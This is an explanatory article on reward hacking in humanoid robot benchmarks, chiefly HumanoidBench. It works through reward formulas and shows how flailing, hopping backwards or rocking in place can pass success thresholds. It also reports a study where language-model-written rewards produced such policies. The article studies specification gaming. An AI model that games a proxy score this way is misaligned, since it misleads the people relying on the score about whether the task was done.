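# Reward exploitation in whole-body humanoid control benchmarks

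## Simulated humanoids, rewards and success scores

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that scores highly under a written formula but fails to do the task the formula's designers intended. It often occurs in simulated humanoid robots, which engineers train on benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as walking, crawling through a tunnel or pushing a box, each with its own scoring formula. In the experiments in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), one controller scored higher by rolling up a staircase than another did by walking up it, because the formula rewarded forward speed.

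A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with a torso, two arms and two legs. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) surveys thirty years of work on controlling these robots. For most of that time, engineers relied on model-based methods, which compute movements from equations for the robot's mechanics. Newer learning methods improve a controller by trial and error or by imitating recorded examples. Trial and error takes too many attempts for an expensive machine that breaks when it falls, so engineers mostly run it in simulation and then transfer the result to hardware. Whole-body control coordinates the legs, trunk and arms. To pull a door open, for instance, a robot must move its whole body backwards while its hand keeps hold of the door.

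### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each time step, the simulator supplies the state, a list of measurements such as joint angles and velocities. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the state into an action, such as a target position for every joint. The simulator then advances the physics by a fraction of a second and computes the reward from the benchmark's formula. This cycle repeats until the episode ends, which happens when time runs out or a termination condition is met, such as the pelvis dropping below a set height.

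The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps. Suppose the reward can never exceed 1 per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that earns 0.9 at every step finishes with 900. A robot that earns the full 1.0 but falls and ends the episode at step 300 finishes with 300. During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, with γ slightly below 1.

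The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The task's name and its description in the documentation don't affect this process. If the designers wanted the humanoid to walk but the reward formula includes only height, uprightness and speed, training can optimize only those three quantities.

### HumanoidBench

Most of the evidence on humanoid reward exploitation concerns one benchmark, *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates the Unitree H1, a full-size commercial humanoid, in the widely used MuJoCo physics engine. The body has 19 actuators (motors) and each of the two dexterous hands adds 21, so the complete robot has 61, and the policy must output 61 numbers fifty times a second. The body alone has 25 degrees of freedom, six more than its actuators. Those six are the position and orientation of the whole robot in space, which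 no motor controls directly. The robot can change them only by pushing against the ground or some other object, which is a large part of why balance is hard.

There are 27 tasks. The 12 locomotion tasks are:

- walk (forward at 1 m/s), run (forward at 5 m/s) and stand;
- crawl (through a tunnel at 1 m/s), hurdle (run at 5 m/s over barriers), stair and slide (up and down steps or slopes at 1 m/s);
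- pole (cross a forest of thin poles without touching them) and maze;
- sit (onto a chair just behind the robot), balance (on an unstable board) and reach (bring the left hand to a random point).

The 15 manipulation tasks range from toy problems to household and warehouse jobs:

- push (slide a box to a point on a table), package (carry a box to a target), truck (unload parcels) and powerlift (raise a barbell);
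- door, cabinet, kitchen, bookshelf and room (gather scattered objects together);
- window (wipe it with a tool), spoon (stir a pot), cube (turn a cube in each hand) and insert (fit a block's ends into two pegs);
- basketball (catch and throw) and highbar (swing on a bar until upside down).

The number of tasks differs between papers. *TDMPBC* (2025) lists 31 tasks (14 locomotion and 17 manipulation), which matches the original number if the easy and hard variants of sit, balance, bookshelf and insert count as separate tasks. Many later studies leave out the hands and control only the 19 body actuators.

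Earlier work used simpler figures. OpenAI's Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite each include a Humanoid, and the Control Suite also includes the CMU Humanoid, which has 56 controllable joints. The robot that rolled up the stairs was a CMU Humanoid.

### Learners and planners

Five learning algorithms recur in the experiments.

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) improves the policy in small steps from data that the current policy has just collected, which uses up a lot of data but works well across thousands of parallel simulations.
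- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) reuses stored data from earlier policies and adds a bonus for randomness in the actions, so that the robot keeps exploring.
- TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) also reuses stored data, and trains its policy with two estimates of future reward, taking the lower one to curb over-optimism.
- DreamerV3 learns a model of how the world responds to actions and trains the policy on sequences imagined inside that model.
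- TD-MPC2 learns such a model too, and picks each action by searching ahead in it.

These methods have become much faster. The first HumanoidBench experiments ran for about 48 hours per algorithm and left most tasks unsolved. A year later, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) solved a range of the tasks in under three hours on a single GPU with FastTD3, a version of TD3 that learns from many simulations at once.

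Model predictive control requires no training. At every time step, a planner simulates sequences of actions over a short horizon, picks the best sequence, carries out its first action, and plans again from the robot's new state. *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (Meser, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to three HumanoidBench tasks. The planner minimises a cost, so the paper converts the reward r into the cost |1 − r|, the distance from the maximum reward of 1. On the walking task, the planner looked 0.35 seconds ahead and took nearly 25 minutes on a laptop to produce 8 seconds of movement.

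Meser and colleagues got physically undesirable movements from the planner when they used HumanoidBench's own reward. The planner has no neural network, so a poorly trained one can't be the cause. Its short horizon may be partly responsible, but when planners and trained policies both go wrong under the same reward formula, the formula is a likely cause.

### What makes a reward exploitable

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, informally describe the phenomenon as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top, which was easier than stacking the blocks.

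They place the fault in the task specification, not in the learning algorithm, which did what it was designed to do. Someone who only wants to compare algorithms may not mind a loophole, since finding one is evidence of a strong optimiser, but it is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked. The problem tends to grow as algorithms improve, because a weak learner may never find the intricate solution that a strong one finds. The drop from 48 hours to three therefore helps training but may also expose more flaws in reward formulas.

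Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. They compare two reward functions, a proxy that the algorithm optimises and a true reward that captures what the designer wants. Write J_proxy and J_true for a policy's expected return under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A).

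In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| B: clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

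Moving from A to B raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. But leaving something out of a proxy doesn't always make the pair hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, any change that raises the proxy gains at least one of those two rooms on balance and loses at most the kitchen, so the true return never falls.

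That second proxy is safe because the robot has only a few possible policies, each a fixed list of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank the policies identically. A policy's return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two directions agree, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

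Nearly any reward is hackable, so describing a humanoid benchmark's reward that way is not very informative. The term means only that a bad change of policy exists, and training might never come near it. Evidence of exploitation has to include an actual policy, with its score and its behaviour.

The formal definition has two further gaps when applied to a walking robot. First, if a formula gives a normal walk and a backwards hop the same reward, those two policies do not make it hackable in the formal sense, yet nothing in training favours the walk. The informal notion of exploitation covers this case, because the hop scores high but misses the task. Second, nobody has written down the true reward for walking properly, so researchers rely on completion tests and human opinion instead. A true reward can be written for small artificial worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues,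 2017), for example, gave each environment a performance function, hidden from the learning agent, that measured the intended behaviour.

### Three failures that look alike on video

A video of a humanoid thrashing on the floor does not show whether the reward is at fault or the robot simply has not learned the task. In the original HumanoidBench experiments, SAC averaged a return of 31.7 on the walk task, where the designers' target was 700. Sferrazza and colleagues traced much of the difficulty on this task to the hands. When they fixed the 42 hand actuators at zero but kept the hands' weight and sensor readings, the algorithms learned significantly faster. This change made the search smaller without altering the reward formula.

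A robot can also get stuck in a mediocre solution. On the hurdle task, Sferrazza and colleagues saw policies that ran forward at the right speed, hit the hurdle in a pose that kept the robot upright, and never tried to jump. DreamerV3, the best of the three algorithms they tested on this task, averaged 126 against a target of 700. On the highbar task, the robot learned to hold on to the bar, because letting go ends the episode, but did not learn to swing. No algorithm averaged 10 or more against a target of 750.

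The hurdle runner would earn more reward by clearing the hurdles than by hitting them, so the specified reward favours the intended behaviour, but training failed to find it. A stronger learner could fix this failure, even though running for speed and ignoring the hurdles looks rather like exploitation. When a formula rewards the wrong behaviour at least as much as the intended one, a stronger learner would not fix the problem and might reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

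A policy exploits a reward in the full sense only when it gets a high score for the wrong behaviour, and many odd-looking policies do not qualify. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write the reward functions. Its human raters watched 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench's walk and crawl tasks. Only nine had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The other 58 may have looked just as strange, but because their scores were low, poor learning could explain their behaviour. So could a poor substitute reward, since the policies were trained on the language models' reward functions and not on the benchmark's.

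Ordinary failure also persists with newer algorithms. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives results for eight learners on the robot without hands. All eight averaged above the 700 target on crawl, but the best average on hurdle was 412. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compares five learners. Their best average was 493 on stair, against a target of 700, and 143 on the harder balance task, against a target of 800. On tasks with such low scores, a bizarre video is weak evidence that the reward is flawed. Crawl, where scores are high, is a better place to look for exploitation.

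### Return, success and judged behaviour

Three kinds of score appear in this literature, and papers sometimes use one as if it were another. One of these, return, is the total that the reward formula produces. It takes little computation and is finely graded, but it measures only what the formula includes.

Success is a yes-or-no judgment of an episode. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026), a benchmark of nine tasks that combine locomotion with object handling, defines a binary success condition for each task. *HUMANO* (2026) reports the percentage of 25 trial runs that succeed. One of the six policies it tests pushed a dolly successfully in 84% of runs, but none of the six sat on a chair successfully in any run. Success tests like these can be independent of the training reward, though they usually check the end state and not how the robot reached it. HumanoidBench instead marks a task as solved when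 the return passes a threshold, so its success measure is a coarser score based on the same reward formula and has the same omissions.

People, or models standing in for them, watch the robot and judge its behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters judge separately whether the robot achieved the task (completion) and whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness). A robot that pushes a box to the right spot with its hip could score well on completion and badly on naturalness.

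Exploitation is easy to overlook because a policy that exploits the reward earns a return, and often a success rate, similar to that of a policy that performs the task as intended.

| What happened | Return | Success | Judged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has not learned | low | fails | poor |
| It is stuck in a mediocre solution | low to middling | usually fails | poor or partial |
| It exploits the reward | high | often passes | poor |
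| It does the intended task | high | passes | good |

The last column is important, but it is the least settled of the three because an unexpected solution can be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and proved pivotal in its match against Lee Sedol, and they concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Whether it is a fault for a humanoid to move unlike a person depends on what the designers wanted but didn't state, which might be that the robot should stay on its feet afterwards, spare its joints, or avoid alarming people nearby.

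## How a benchmark reward is built and what it leaves out

HumanoidBench's locomotion rewards are short formulas that combine a few measurements, such as head height and forward speed. Sferrazza and colleagues print every formula, so anyone can calculate the return a particular movement would earn without training a policy. The calculation assumes an idealised movement that the robot keeps up for all 1,000 steps of an episode. Finding out whether a learning algorithm would discover that movement requires an experiment.

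### The tolerance function

Most of the formulas rely on the tolerance function, which converts a measurement into a score between 0 and 1. It comes from the software behind the DeepMind Control Suite, and the paper on that software, *dm_control* (2020), defines it. HumanoidBench writes it as

tol(x, (lower, upper), m)

where x is the measurement, lower and upper are the ends of the acceptable range, and m is the margin. The score is 1 anywhere inside the range. With a margin of zero, it drops to 0 as soon as x leaves the range. With a positive margin, it falls gradually as x moves away, and reaches a preset value at distance m. Designers choose both that value and the shape of the curve. Some curves reach zero at the margin and others never quite reach it. The simplest is a straight line:

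tol = max(0, 1 − d/m)

where d is the distance from x to the nearest end of the range. On the walk task, the acceptable range for forward speed starts at 1 m/s and has no upper end, and the margin is 1. A robot moving at 0.7 m/s is 0.3 short of the range, so on a straight line it scores 0.7. At a standstill it scores 0, and at 3 m/s it scores 1.

Sferrazza and colleagues do not give the shapes of their reward curves. Closely related formulas appear in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, a robot simulator's adaptation of the Control Suite's humanoid tasks. It uses the same constants for torso tilt, sets the height margin to the same quarter of the target height, and weights motor effort the same way. Its scores for speed and tilt fall linearly to zero at the margin, and its effort score follows the curve 1 − (d/m)². The calculations here assume that HumanoidBench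 uses these shapes too. If HumanoidBench's speed curve were instead a bell shape that had a value of 0.1 at the margin, a motionless robot would receive a tenth of the speed score. The returns would shift by up to about 100 points, but a motionless robot would still fall short of every threshold discussed below.

### Posture and effort

Several tasks share a set of building blocks:

- height = tol(head height in metres, (1.65, ∞), 0.4125)
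- upright = tol(z, (0.9, ∞), 1.9)
- stand = height × upright
- e = 0.2 × [4 + mean of tol(uᵢ, (0, 0), 10)]
- stable = stand × e

In the upright term, z is the cosine of the torso's angle from vertical, which is 1 when the torso is vertical, 0 when it is horizontal and −1 when it is upside down. The term gives its full score when z is at least 0.9, so the robot can lean by up to 26 degrees without losing any score. Beyond that the score falls slowly, because the margin extends to z = −1. A torso at 45 degrees still scores 0.90, and a horizontal one scores 0.53. The height term is much stricter, with a margin of only 41 centimetres, so it provides most of the incentive for the robot to stay on its feet.

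The effort term e is supposed to encourage economical movement. Here uᵢ is the input to actuator i, and the tolerance function gives 1 for zero input and less for larger inputs in either direction. The mean over all actuators lies between 0 and 1, so e lies between

0.2 × (4 + 0) = 0.8 and 0.2 × (4 + 1) = 1.0.

Driving every actuator as hard as possible therefore lowers the reward by 20 percent. Driving only one that hard has very little effect. On the robot with hands, which has 61 actuators, it lowers the reward by at most 0.2/61 per step, or about 3 points over an episode. On the robot without hands, which has 19, it lowers the reward by about 11 points.

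The penalty for flailing may be even smaller. Sferrazza and colleagues call u the vector of "actuation inputs", and they scale the policy's actions to lie between −1 and 1. If u means those scaled actions, no input can exceed a tenth of the margin, so each input scores at least 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and e is at least 0.998. If u means physical forces, which can be far greater than 10, e can get close to its minimum of 0.8.

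The effort term also ignores changes over time. A motor that alternates between inputs of 5 and −5 at every step scores the same as one that holds a steady input of 5, although only the first makes the robot shake. Meser and colleagues measured shaking as the average squared joint velocity. On the stand task, where the robot should hardly move, their planner averaged 1.49 under HumanoidBench's reward and 0.01 under a more detailed cost function that they wrote. Some of the extra motion may have been stumbling, since planning only a short time ahead under HumanoidBench's reward also led to poor balance.

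### What the walk reward pays for

The reward for the walk task multiplies the stable term by a speed term:

R = stable × tol(v_x, (1, ∞), 1)

where v_x is forward speed in metres per second. The success threshold is a return of 700. The table gives returns calculated from this formula, with 0.8 as the value of e for flailing.

| Movement, for 1,000 steps | Stand | Effort e | Speed | Calculated return |
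|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effortless walk at 1 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Effortless run at 3 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Effortless walk at 0.7 m/s | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 700 |
| Violent flailing, upright, at 1 m/s | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 800 |
| Violent flailing, upright, at 0.875 m/s | 1 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 700 |
| Standing still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that thrashes every joint as hard as it can, but stays upright and keeps up its speed, scores 800 points, 100 above the threshold of 700. It could slow down by an eighth and still reach the threshold. Normal walking also takes some effort, so it earns somewhat less than 1,000 points and beats thrashing by less than 200.

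The formula contains only head height, torso tilt, motor input and forward speed. It has no term for the feet, arms, heading or gait. Nothing requires the feet to alternate, so a two-footed hop can score as well as a step. The height range has no upper limit, so a hop doesn't lose points for lifting the head. The speed range has no upper limit either, although Sferrazza and colleagues describe the objective as keeping forward velocity close to 1 m/s. They include sideways speed in the reward for the stand task, where the robot is supposed to stay in place, but not for the walk task, so a walking robot can drift sideways without losing points as long as it also moves forward.

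The cost that Meser and colleagues wrote gives an idea of what a fuller specification needs. Their stability terms cover seven quantities. Three of them, head height, the velocity of the centre of mass and the size of the control signal, overlap with what HumanoidBench already measures. The other four have no counterpart in the walk reward:

- the height of the pelvis above the feet;
- whether the centre of mass lies between the feet, seen from above;
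- how far the body departs from a standard posture;
- the direction the robot faces.

With these terms added, the planner's median HumanoidBench reward on the walk task stayed at the maximum of 1 per step. With HumanoidBench's reward alone, it fell almost to zero once the simulation ran past two seconds. So a stable, realistic walk can earn the maximum reward, but many other movements also earn the maximum or close to it.

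A learner can settle on a violent gait that works, even though a calmer one would score higher. For a policy that already earns 800 points, calmer movements could add at most 200 through the effort term, but the policy would lose 400 if they made the robot fall halfway through the episode.

### Running, stairs and slides

The run task uses the same formula with a target of 5 m/s and a margin of 5. Below the target, the speed score falls in proportion to speed, so a robot with perfect posture and no effort penalty reaches 700 at 3.5 m/s.

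The stair task does include the feet:

R = e × tol(v_x, (1, ∞), 1) × upright((0.5, 1), 1.9) × foot_left × foot_right

Each foot term is tol(head height − foot height, (1.2, ∞), 0.45), which is at its maximum when the head is at least 1.2 metres above that foot. Measuring height from the feet makes sense on stairs because the ground rises and falls. But the terms don't measure where a foot lands or whether the robot uses the steps one after another. The upright term is also looser than on flat ground, and the robot can lean up to 60 degrees without reducing it.

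HumanoidBench ends the stair episode when the torso's vertical component drops below 0.1, a tilt of about 84 degrees. The CMU Humanoid that rolled up a staircase would trigger this rule during its first roll. A reward for forward speed alone allows rolling, but HumanoidBench's reward formula and termination rule together exclude it.

The slide task, which has slopes in place of steps, uses the same formula but a stricter termination rule. Its episode ends when the vertical component falls below 0.6, a tilt of about 53 degrees. The upright term starts to fall only below 0.5, so it equals 1 throughout the episode and has no effect on the return or on what the robot learns.

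### Which way is forward

The speed term depends on what "forward" means, which Sferrazza and colleagues describe in two ways. Their description of the walk task refers to velocity in the "global x-direction", a fixed direction in the simulated world. Their appendix defines v_x as velocity along the robot's own forward axis, which turns with its body.

The two definitions penalise different movements. A robot that turns round and hops backwards down the track at 1 m/s earns the full speed score if speed is measured along the world axis, where its speed is +1 m/s. It earns nothing if speed is measured along its own axis, because −1 m/s lies outside the margin. A robot that walks in a circle at 1 m/s always moves forward along its own axis, so under that definition it earns the full score without getting anywhere. Along the world axis it earns credit only on the half of the circle that leads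 down the track, and its average score is 1/π, or about 0.32.

The evidence suggests that walking speed is measured along the world axis, not the robot's. ManiSkill uses the x component of the centre of mass velocity without rotating it into the robot's frame. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a hand-written policy that hops while facing backwards scores well on HumanoidBench's reward, which would be hard to explain if moving backwards counted as negative speed. If so, the walk reward doesn't measure heading.

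Measuring speed along the robot's own axis would stop rewarding the backwards hop but would start rewarding walking in a circle. To reward walking down the track while facing along it, a designer would need a separate term for heading, like the one Meser and colleagues added. The ManiSkill file also contains a function that rewards horizontal speed in any direction, which would give full credit to both the circle and the backwards hop.

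### Crawl and pole

The crawl reward is mostly a weighted sum:

R = tunnel × (0.1 × e + 0.25 × body height + 0.25 × orientation + 0.4 × speed)

The body height term scores the heights of the head and the robot's inertial sensor separately, with full marks between 0.6 and 1 metre above the floor, and takes the lower score. The orientation term compares the pelvis with a crawling position, pitched forward by roughly 80 degrees. The speed term is the same as in the walk task. The tunnel term is 1 if the robot's sideways position is between −1 and 1 metre and 0 otherwise, and it multiplies the rest of the reward.

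A robot that takes up the right posture and then does nothing earns

0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6

per step, or about 600 over an episode. It is 100 points short of the threshold, and the speed term is worth up to 400, so it needs only a quarter of that term. On a straight-line curve, it gets there at 0.25 m/s, a quarter of the target speed. The starting position costs a little, since each episode begins with the robot standing, but there is no rule that ends the episode early.

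Effort matters even less here than on the walk task. The term has a weight of only 0.1 and can't fall below 0.8, so even the most violent movement lowers its contribution only from 0.10 to 0.08, a loss of 20 points out of 1,000. The formula does not include hands or knees, so a robot that slides on its chest can earn the same reward as one that crawls, provided that its height and pitch are right. The tunnel term checks only the robot's sideways coordinate, so a robot that has not yet entered the tunnel can receive its full value.

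The pole task, in which the robot has to cross a forest of thin poles, also adds its main terms:

R = γ × (0.5 × stable + 0.5 × tol(v_x, (1, ∞), 1))

The multiplier γ is 0.1 while the robot touches a pole and 1 otherwise. A robot that stands still throughout receives the full stable term and hits nothing, so it scores about 500. A robot that moves forward at 0.4 m/s without a collision reaches 700.

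The task is described as travelling "without colliding" with the poles, but the success threshold allows some contact. If an otherwise perfect robot moves at full speed and touches a pole on a fraction f of its steps, its average reward is 1 − 0.9f. It can therefore touch poles for up to a third of the episode and still reach the threshold of 0.7.

### Multiplied terms and added terms

Tolerance scores lie between 0 and 1, and so do their products and weighted averages. *dm_control* points out that this makes the scores easy to combine either way. Whether a benchmark multiplies or averages them has a large effect on how much reward a robot can earn without doing the task, as the calculated figures for five tasks show. These figures assume correct posture and no collisions.

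| Task | Main terms | Return without moving | Speed for 700, effortless | Speed for 700, flailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | multiplied | 0 | 0.70 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| stair | multiplied | 0 | 0.70 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| run | multiplied | 0 | 3.5 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
| pole | added | 500 | 0.40 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| crawl | added | 600 | 0.25 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

When a formula multiplies its terms, the result can never exceed the lowest of them, so one complete failure reduces the whole reward to zero. On the walk task, a robot with perfect posture earns no reward if it does not move. If the formula adds its terms instead, the robot loses only the weight of the term it fails.

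*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the crawl reward as a product of posture, speed and effort, whereas Sferrazza and colleagues give it as a sum. If it were a product, a motionless robot would earn nothing, and a robot would need to reach 0.7 m/s to pass. But one of the hand-written policies in *A Bird's-Eye View* rocks in place and scores well, which fits a sum better.

Multiplying reward terms has drawbacks, which is probably why designers don't do it everywhere. Early in training, a robot that can stand but not yet walk gets no reward for standing from a strict product. A sum gives it partial credit, which the learning algorithm can build on. Products also get harsher as terms are added. Five terms at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59, which is below the threshold, while their average is 0.9.

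ManiSkill's version of the walk task multiplies its reward terms much as HumanoidBench does, adds 1 for staying up, and halves the total. The robot therefore earns at least 0.5 for every step on which its torso stays within the permitted height range, whether or not it walks.

Multiplying reward terms enforces a requirement only if its term can come close to zero. The effort term multiplies the whole walk reward, but it can't drop below 0.8, so it has about the same influence as a small added bonus. Neither multiplying nor adding terms enforces a requirement that has no term, such as alternating the feet.

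### Success as a cut-off on return

Sferrazza and colleagues draw HumanoidBench's success thresholds on their graphs as dashed lines that "qualitatively indicate task success". Later work often treats these lines as a strict test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, counts a return of 700 as success on walk and crawl. To compare returns with human ratings, it divides the returns by 700 and caps the result at 1, so returns of 700 and 1,000 get the same score.

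These are the 2024 baseline results for four of the tasks, on the robot with hands. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the maximum return in brackets. Both are means over three training runs.

| Task | Threshold | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 700 | 800 (932) | 782 (900) | 32 (69) |
| run | 700 | 634 (896) | 93 (227) | 5 (105) |
| crawl | 700 | 879 (985) | 957 (985) | 330 (627) |
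| stair | 700 | 131 (411) | 70 (252) | 14 (43) |

Each algorithm had 48 hours to train, which allowed about 10 million steps for DreamerV3 and SAC and about 2 million for TD-MPC2. Whether an algorithm counts as having solved a task can depend on whether its average or its maximum is compared with the threshold. On run, for example, DreamerV3's average is below the threshold, but its maximum is well above it.

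Every algorithm had its highest returns on crawl, whose reward adds terms together, while stair, whose reward multiplies five terms, was among the tasks with the lowest returns. This difference in how the terms are combined may explain part of the gap, although climbing stairs is also harder. SAC's maximum return on crawl was 627, close to the 600 that a motionless robot in the right posture would earn. We can't tell from the return alone whether SAC had learned to crawl slowly in a good posture or to move faster in a bad one.

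Newer learning algorithms reach the thresholds more easily. RoboVerse, a robot-learning platform that includes a version of HumanoidBench, reports that FastTD3 reaches the walk and stand thresholds in under 10 minutes on one graphics card. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives average returns for eight algorithms on the pole task, using the robot without hands. Four averaged above 700, with the best at 883, and two averaged below 400, less than the robot would have earned by standing still.

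Because these thresholds are cut-offs on the return, a robot can meet them with the behaviours calculated above. The walk threshold leaves 300 points of slack, and the effort term can take away at most 200. The stand threshold is 800, exactly what a robot would earn by staying upright in one place while flailing as hard as it could.

A higher threshold would exclude some of these behaviours. On walk, a robot flailing at the effort term's floor cannot score above 800. On crawl, a return of 957, like TD-MPC2's, requires an average speed score of at least 0.89, so those robots must have covered ground. But flailing lowers the crawl return by only 20 points, so only a threshold above 980 would exclude it. If the walk task measures speed along the world axis, no threshold can exclude a backwards hop, because a hop with good posture and low effort can score as high as a walk.

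## Walking and crawling scores earned without walking or crawling

The calculations above don't show whether trained policies actually earn high returns by flailing or hopping. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, provides the most direct evidence. The paper compares methods of writing rewards and also examines whether higher scores meant better behaviour, which two of the researchers judged by rating videos of the trained robots.

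### Forty policies per search

Engineers usually design rewards by writing a formula, training a policy, watching the result and adjusting the formula. The methods in the study automate this loop.

1. A language model reads a description of the task and of the simulator, and writes several candidate rewards as short Python functions. It doesn't see the specified reward, the formula that ships with the benchmark.
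2. Automatic checks reject code that fails to run.
3. A learning algorithm trains one policy on each remaining candidate.
4. The method scores the policies and keeps the best candidate.
5. The language model receives the scores and other feedback, and revises the reward.

The candidate rewards vary a lot in quality. In one round on a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a suite of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the language model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

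In the main comparison, each HumanoidBench search trained 40 policies over five rounds of eight candidates. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the rewards. The learner was FastTD3 with SimbaV2 networks. SimbaV2, a design from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps large networks stable during training by rescaling their weights and internal signals to a fixed length. The 93 HumanoidBench searches took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly 35 minutes per policy.

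The methods differ in how they pick the best candidate. On HumanoidBench, the supervised ones use the return under the specified reward. The unsupervised ones, such as RDA, have no access to that return and rely on a model that takes images of the robot as input. In both cases the learner maximises a reward that the language model wrote, and HumanoidBench's own reward is used at most to select the best candidate from each batch of eight.

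### What the raters saw

The two raters judged 257 clips from 22 tasks in four benchmark suites. They gave each clip a score from one to five for completion and, in three of the four suites, another for naturalness. They also recorded how confident they were. The clips came in random order, with no indication of which method had produced them.

The researchers rescaled completion ratings and benchmark scores to run from 0 to 1. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the clips in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

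| Suite | Clips | Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (tabletop arm) | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (arm assisting a patient) | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walk and crawl) | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Of the 73 HumanoidBench naturalness ratings, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. None of the nine policies that earned more than 75% of the specified reward got more than 2 out of 5 for naturalness. In the illustrated examples, the robots flail frantically on both tasks.

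It's unclear what 75% means. If it means 75% of the 700-point success threshold, the scale the study uses to compare returns with ratings, it corresponds to a return of 525. On crawl, a motionless robot in the right posture would earn more than that. Some of the nine may therefore not have reached the benchmark's success threshold.

The correlation of 0.26 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.47, and the researchers call that interval optimistic because it comes from only two tasks. The average completion rating was 0.10, with nearly all the clips near the bottom of the scale, and a correlation is not very informative when one of the two quantities hardly varies. The researchers left out the naturalness correlation for HumanoidBench for the same reason.

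Some of the disagreement may also come from raters misjudging the videos rather than from the reward. Forward speed is hard to judge from a video of a robot with a strange gait. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, probably because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. One Assistax policy for scratching an itch scored well on the specified reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

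Speed is less of a problem for the naturalness ratings, because a rater can see that a robot is thrashing without knowing its speed. So the nine high-scoring policies are better evidence of reward exploitation than the correlation is.

### Two policies written by hand

A learned policy may flail and still score well for any of three reasons. FastTD3 may tend to find jerky movements, the language model may have written a reward that encourages them, or HumanoidBench's formula may fail to penalise them. Examining the learned policies alone isn't enough to tell which of these is responsible.

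The researchers therefore scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earn returns comparable to those of the nine learned policies. Neither was trained, so their high scores can't come from FastTD3 or the language model. They must come from the specified reward, which doesn't measure which way the robot faces on walk and adds its terms together on crawl.

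A rough calculation suggests that a robot could pass the crawl task by rocking back and forth. It earns about 600 points for holding the right posture without moving. The speed term can't drop below zero, so the robot earns points when it rocks forward and loses none when it rocks back. If its speed swings smoothly between 1 m/s forward and 1 m/s backward, it averages 1/π, or about 0.32, of the full speed score. The speed term has a weight of 0.4, so this adds about 127 points, for a total of about 727. At two rocks per second, the robot would move only about 8 centimetres either side of its starting point.

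The scripted policies prove that a policy can score highly while avoiding the task, but not that a learner would find such a policy, since someone who has read the formula can design an exploit that training might never reach. The nine learned policies provide partial evidence that a learner could find one. Training did produce strange movements that score well, although it was maximising other rewards.

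### What two raters and two tasks can't settle

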